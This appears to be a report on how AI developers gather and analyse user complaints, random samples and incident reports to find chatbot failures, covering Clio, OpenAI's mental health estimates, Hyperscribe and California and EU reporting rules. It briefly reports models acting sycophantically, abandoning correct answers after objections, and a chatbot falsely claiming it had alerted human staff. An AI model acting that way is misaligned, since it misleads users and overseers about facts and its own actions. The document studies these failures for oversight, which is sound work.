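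A model that changes its answer after a user objects may be correcting a mistake rather than being sycophantic. On arithmetic problems, one model recalculated after an objection and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A test that only counts changed answers can't distinguish these cases, so it should include questions with known answers.

Sycophancy shows little sign of falling steadily in newer models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave people more points in favour of their view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), Google's Gemini models had an average sycophancy score of 1.43 in generation 2.0, 1.83 in 2.5 and 1.48 in 3.0. Neither result shows how much training on user feedback contributed, because the developers changed many other things between versions.

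### Feedback kept out of training

A developer can keep some feedback out of training so that it can still serve as a measure. Suppose it trains on ratings from 90 percent of users and sets aside the rest. If the reward model has only picked up quirks of the first group, the ratings from the second won't improve, and the developer will notice. But if people in both groups like flattery, both sets of ratings will rise, because setting aside some ratings can't correct a preference that all the users share.

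It helps more to keep a different kind of evidence out of training. Written complaints, or answers to a follow-up question a week later, may reveal problems that the rating button misses, as the public posts about GPT-4o did. These sources can also lose their value if the developer uses them to choose between versions. A company that trains 20 versions and releases the one with the fewest complaints has selected partly for failures that users don't notice, even if it never trained on the complaints.

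Frequent releases also leave the developer with few reports on each version. A company that releases a new version every five hours will release more than 30 in a week, so even 300 complaints that week would average fewer than ten per version. Many will arrive after the version they describe has been replaced. The developer can pool reports from several versions, but then it may not be able to tell which update caused a failure.

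Individual complaints help a developer find failures however it trains its model, because an engineer can still read the conversation and check what went wrong. To find out whether failures have become rarer, the developer needs reviewers to grade random conversations from before and after the training, without seeing users' ratings. If it uses some of those grades to choose which version to release, it should measure the chosen version's failure rate again on conversations it didn't use to make the choice.

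## What must a reporting system add before its reports can guide decisions?

A complaint is a sign that something may have gone wrong. Before deciding what to do, the developer needs to know whether the failure is real, how common it is and which version of the model causes it. After attempting a fix, the developer needs to know whether it worked. Developers can't answer most of these questions from complaints alone.

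### From 30 complaints to a fix

A hypothetical chatbot has 10 million conversations a month. In one month, users file 30 complaints that it advised someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine.

Staff first read all 30 complaints. Six repeat a screenshot from another complaint, and in four the patient's doctor had already said to stop. Another five are too vague for staff to find the conversation, so 15 remain. Staff keep the vague ones in case a later report clarifies them.

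Next, the staff send each of the 15 users' messages to the current version 20 times. Of the 300 answers, 45 (15 percent) recommend stopping the medicine, mostly when the user had described an unpleasant side effect and asked whether it would be reasonable to quit. The staff now know that the failure is real and roughly what triggers it. But 15 percent is not the failure rate in ordinary use, because every message they tested had already drawn bad advice once.

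They estimate that rate by using a classifier to find the month's 100,000 conversations about prescribed medicines and having reviewers read a random 2,000 of them. Eight contain the bad advice, which is 0.4 percent, or about 400 conversations a month. With only eight cases, the true number could easily be anywhere from 170 to 790. Planted errors or capture-recapture could also help estimate how many failures went unreported, but the random sample measures the failure rate directly.

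The staff then run 1,000 messages from the sampled conversations through the current version and the one before it, ten times each. The current version gives the bad advice in 41 of 10,000 answers and the older one in 9. Unless a handful of messages account for the whole difference, the latest update probably made the problem worse.

Restoring the old version would be quick but would also undo the update's improvements, so the developer instead instructs the model to suggest talking to the prescriber before stopping a medicine. A month later, reviewers read another 2,000 conversations and find two cases, down from eight. If nothing had changed, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 11 percent of the time. Samples of 10,000 with 40 and 10 cases would leave little doubt. Reviewers should also check that the chatbot hasn't begun to question doctors who tell patients to stop a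 medicine. The developer also has to keep the test conversations out of training, or the model may learn only to pass them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a similar cycle for mental health. The company defines a problem, measures it, asks outside experts to review the definitions, changes the model or the product, and measures again.

### How Clio groups conversations

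Nobody can read 10 million conversations, and many users would not want a stranger to read theirs. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in conversations without having people read them, and the study of disempowerment in Claude's conversations used it. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how the tool works.

In Clio, a model first describes each conversation, for instance by its topic, and leaves out identifying details. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and groups the conversations by these numbers. Another model writes a title and summary for each group from a sample of its conversations. Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a further check removes summaries that contain private information. Analysts see the remaining groups arranged under broader headings.

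Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94 percent under the right broad topic, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. This test measured sorting by subject, which is easier than recognising a subtly harmful answer.

Anthropic drops some of Clio's privacy protections for safety work. Clio then keeps small groups, skips the final privacy check, and can link its results to individual accounts. A few authorised employees may read conversations that it flags. Clio once found many accounts asking for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they formed a coordinated scheme, and Anthropic removed the accounts. User reports would be unlikely to have exposed the scheme, because the users were running it.

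Clio has also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's automated safety filters. The filters flagged harmless requests for help with job applications and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single extreme case of misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It also cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

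Its categories can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. According to Anthropic (2026), the researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations themselves. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's conversations, and nobody could read those conversations to check the categories.

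The privacy protections are also imperfect. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private details from artificial medical conversations in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic acknowledged the risk, and an outside audit of the pilot failed to identify any user, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit did not rule out their kind of attack.

### OpenAI's estimates of suicidal planning and psychosis

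In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so the estimates correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. Nobody could have calculated these figures from the 93 complaints the FTC released to Gizmodo.

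OpenAI described these estimates as initial and warned that they might "change materially". When a condition is very rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more people without it than with it. For example, if 1,000 of a million users show signs of psychosis, a classifier that detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of everyone else would flag 900 people correctly and about 2,000 wrongly.

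| | Signs of psychosis | No signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 1,998 | 2,898 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 997,002 | 997,102 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 0.29 percent of users, nearly three times the true share, and 69 percent of the people it flags are false alarms. A developer that knows both error rates can correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

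Here that gives (0.29% − 0.2%) / (90% − 0.2%), or 0.1 percent. But the result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the developer mistakenly used 0.25 percent for that rate instead of 0.2 percent, the estimate would fall to 0.04 percent, less than half the true figure.

Clinicians could read a random sample of the flagged conversations and would find about 31 percent to be genuine cases. Missed cases are much harder to measure, because only about one in 10,000 unflagged users is a genuine case. A classifier may also miss people whose messages look harmless one at a time. OpenAI has since written that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across a conversation.

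OpenAI's percentages count users who may be in distress, not failures by ChatGPT. The company estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut by 65 percent the rate of answers that fell short of its standards, both for suicide and self-harm and for other serious mental health problems. It did not give the rates in ordinary use before and after the update. A drop from 10 to 3.5 percent and a drop from 1 to 0.35 percent are both reductions of 65 percent, but the first would leave ten times as many bad answers.

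OpenAI published scores on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. Automated graders found 92 percent of the new model's answers acceptable, compared with 27 percent for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models perform in ordinary use. Such answers are also hard to judge. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

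### Why random samples still need reports

Reviewers of random conversations can find failures that users never notice, but they will usually miss very rare ones. Suppose a failure occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, or 100 times a month for a chatbot that has 10 million conversations a month. Reviewers who read 10,000 random conversations from that month have about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one case. If each affected user has a 2 percent chance of reporting the failure, the developer has about an 87 percent chance of receiving at least one report.

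Reports can also describe a kind of failure that nobody has defined yet. A user in Pennsylvania complained to the FTC that a chatbot had falsely claimed to have alerted human support staff. OpenAI's classifier for suicidal planning would not detect that failure. After such a complaint, a developer can define the failure and search a random sample for similar cases.

Conversation logs don't show what users do afterward, a limit Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge for Clio. A log might contain a man's question about quitting his medication and the chatbot's answer, while only his mother knows whether he quit and what happened to him. She may never have seen the answer. Combining her report with the log would give a much fuller account, but the developer would have to open one person's conversations at another person's request. A reporting system needs a rule for when that is justified, especially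 if the user is an adult who hasn't agreed.

### What investigators found behind 107 comments

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, followed complaints through to changes in Hyperscribe, an AI agent that listens to medical appointments and writes entries in the patient's electronic record. Several of the researchers work for its maker, Canvas Medical. Clinicians who used Hyperscribe left 107 comments between September and December 2025.

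The largest group, 42 comments, was about entries that Hyperscribe had failed to produce properly, such as a one-sentence treatment plan. Another 22 concerned the controls, 18 the level of detail, and 8 confusion over who had spoken. Praise appeared in 26 comments. Some comments belonged to more than one group.

Hyperscribe once mixed up speakers and recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The software logs each stage of its work, so engineers could trace the mistake to vague instructions at the stage that turns a transcript into actions. They rewrote the instructions to distinguish patients, clinicians and relatives, and switched to speech recognition software that was better at telling speakers apart. Comments about mixed-up speakers then dropped to two. Since the engineers made both changes, the comments can't show which one helped.

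A count of complaints would overstate the number of software faults, because many complaints did not lead to a repair. Shah and colleagues list 19 outcomes of investigations. In seven, staff explained to the customer that Hyperscribe was working as designed. Six were improvements, four were requests for custom settings and two were requests for new features. But "working as designed" is the company's own judgment, and a design that doctors misunderstand can also put patients at risk.

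The share of comments that reported errors fell from 79 percent in September to 30 percent in December, while the share with praise rose from 14 to 45 percent. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that their process improved the product. Percentages of comments can't establish that, because they don't show how often Hyperscribe failed. For example, if 11 of 14 comments in September and 12 of 40 in December reported errors, the percentages would be the same, but the number of error reports would have risen slightly. The clinicians who commented may also have been unusually engaged, as the researchers acknowledge.

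The company separately tested seven versions on 823 cases, most of them from real appointments, using scoring criteria written for each case. The median score stayed between 83 and 84 percent for the first four versions, which included the kinds of changes to instructions and data formats that engineers had made in response to comments. It then rose to about 95 percent when the team switched to newer underlying models. Most of the measured improvement therefore probably came from better models rather than from the fixes clinicians had asked for.

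The comments were still useful, because the tests could not detect everything. One clinician complained of having to resume a paused recording before stopping it. Tests on finished transcripts could not have found that problem, and the company redesigned the controls. One of the clinicians who wrote the scoring criteria also described many cases in which Hyperscribe had recorded a clinician's story about their own life as part of the patient's history.

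### Reviewing one failure in depth

Surgeons hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where colleagues reconstruct how a patient came to harm and what should change, without trying to assign blame. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose doing the same for errors and near misses involving clinical AI in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*. After someone detects a problem, staff record the basic facts and preserve the evidence, including the prompt, the answer, the model version and any logs. A group with varied expertise then reviews the case, assigns someone to carry out each change and checks that they do.

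The reviewers classify a case by what exposed the weakness, how the risk arose, how it affected care and what should change. One of the proposal's examples concerns methotrexate, which patients with rheumatoid arthritis take once a week. Taking it daily can kill them. A new patient's records omit how often she takes it, but her pill bottle is labeled for daily use. The model recommends a refill for daily use. Retraining the model might prevent this mistake, but the records would still be incomplete. Mui and colleagues therefore also suggest an automatic check on how often patients take methotrexate, a step for verifying outside records, and a pharmacist's review of risky refills.

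Two clinicians classified five such cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. This is weak evidence that the method is reliable, because both clinicians co-wrote the paper and the researchers had produced the cases by prompting commercial models. No hospital has yet tested whether the reviews prevent errors. The proposal also covers only AI used by health care staff. A developer reviewing the Utah complaint this way would lack the medical records and might be unable to interview the son.

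A review of this kind takes too long to do for every complaint, so an organisation should choose what to review by the seriousness of the problem rather than the number of complaints. Shah and colleagues describe an issue that needs extended investigation, in which one patient's data ends up in another's record for unknown reasons. One such report deserves a review before a dozen complaints about wordy notes.

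### Who should run the system?

Dai and colleagues set three conditions in their proposal for "aggregated individual reporting", first published in 2025 and revised in June 2026. People must be able to report their experiences with a specific AI system, someone must combine the reports over time, and certain patterns in them must lead to action. The developer, a client such as a hospital, or an outside body could run the reporting system.

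A developer can change the model, but it can also keep embarrassing findings quiet. A hospital that buys AI tools can warn its staff, restrict how they use a tool and press the company for changes, but it can't retrain the tools. An outside body mostly has to rely on publicity or legal action, and outside projects tend to run out of money. Dai and colleagues describe a Mozilla project in which volunteers used a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. The project found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result.

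Gailmard and colleagues concentrate on government systems. They reviewed 21 studies of reporting in health, transport and digital security, and compared the designs of 11 systems. They recommend at first requiring developers to report only a narrow set of severe events, while letting everyone report lesser harms voluntarily. Very broad requirements could overwhelm an agency with trivial reports, but they acknowledge that a narrow list leaves out known problems such as bias.

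They also argue that people who report their own mistakes need protection. In American aviation, pilots can report near misses to a confidential system run by NASA and get some protection from penalties such as licence suspension. An AI developer that fears lawsuits or bad publicity has a similar reason to keep quiet. Protection could encourage it to report, but the law would have to exclude wilful misconduct. Otherwise, a developer could avoid punishment for recklessness by reporting it.

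Gailmard and colleagues add that regulators need usage figures as well as reports, so a law that required developers to report only incidents would not be enough. Bommasani and colleagues note that regulators may not always need new powers over AI to act on what they learn, because existing consumer or safety law may already apply.

A third proposal, by Longpre and colleagues in 2025, is about how people should disclose flaws in AI models. Dai and colleagues say it covers the legal background and existing disclosure methods, and includes a sample process and a worksheet for reporting a flaw. They want to use much of it but argue that it isn't enough, because disclosure usually leads a company to fix one flaw at a time.

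The better approach depends on the failure. One good report was enough for the slowdown that a user traced in OpenAI's Codex, but biased salary advice shows up only when someone compares many reports or conversations.

### Settling complaints or looking for patterns

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) runs a public database of complaints about banks and other financial companies. The bureau passes each complaint to the company, which must respond. Dai and colleagues contrast this with VAERS, whose staff look for patterns across reports.

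Under the CFPB's approach, the person who complains gets an answer, which matters to someone with a wrong charge. But if a bank corrects 500 wrong charges one by one, the fault that caused them may remain. Researchers have found troubling patterns by analysing the CFPB's complaints together, so the data could support more than individual answers, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or legislation that had come from such findings.

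An AI developer could respond to individual reports and also use them to look for wider failures. If a chatbot gave someone the wrong tax deadline, support staff could give that user the correct one, and analysts could check whether the same error appeared in other conversations. Replying to users might also encourage them to report again.

### What a report should contain

A long form discourages people from reporting, so the product should fill in as much of it as possible. Mui and colleagues and Dai and colleagues suggest some of the fields in the table, and the methods for analysing reports require the rest.

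| Who supplies it | Information |
|---|---|
| The product, automatically | Exact model version and settings; date and time; app or website; language; the conversation, if the user agrees |
| The person reporting | What went wrong; what a good answer would have been; what they did next; any harm; whether they are the user, a relative or a professional; whether they have reported it elsewhere |
| The investigator | Type of failure; duplicates; whether the failure can be reproduced; likely cause; what will change, who is responsible and when to check the result |

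Asking what a good answer would have been helps separate a false statement from an unwelcome one. Asking what the person did next provides information that no log contains. People should be able to skip either question and to report without a transcript, which relatives often won't have.

California's official form for serious AI incidents requires much less. Under the law as published by CounselStack, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved a developer's internal use of its model. The law does not require the model version or a transcript, so an official would often have to ask for them before anyone could reproduce the problem.

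### Where the public can report in December 2026

The form is part of a reporting channel that California created under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Members of the public and developers can report "critical safety incidents" confidentially through a portal, which the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

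Few users will ever have a critical safety incident to report. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, these incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and cases in which loss of control over a leading model, theft of it, or tampering with it causes death or injury. An invented court case doesn't qualify, and the Utah mother's complaint probably doesn't either.

Developers have separate duties. According to Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, developers of leading models must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months, according to Cal OES. None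 of these duties requires developers to pass on ordinary user complaints.

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets anyone who believes that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The complaint has to concern a breach of the Act, and a chatbot can give a wrong answer without anyone having broken it. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches. Under the Act's original timetable, both articles apply from 2 August 2026, though the legal right to complain doesn't guarantee a convenient way to do so in every country. The Act separately requires companies to notify authorities of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems.

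For more ordinary failures, Americans can complain to the FTC, as the Utah mother did, or to the CFPB if the complaint is about a financial company. They can also tell the FDA about a problem with a medical device that uses AI. In June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system in mainstream use that collected people's reports about a particular AI system, looked for patterns in them and acted on the results.
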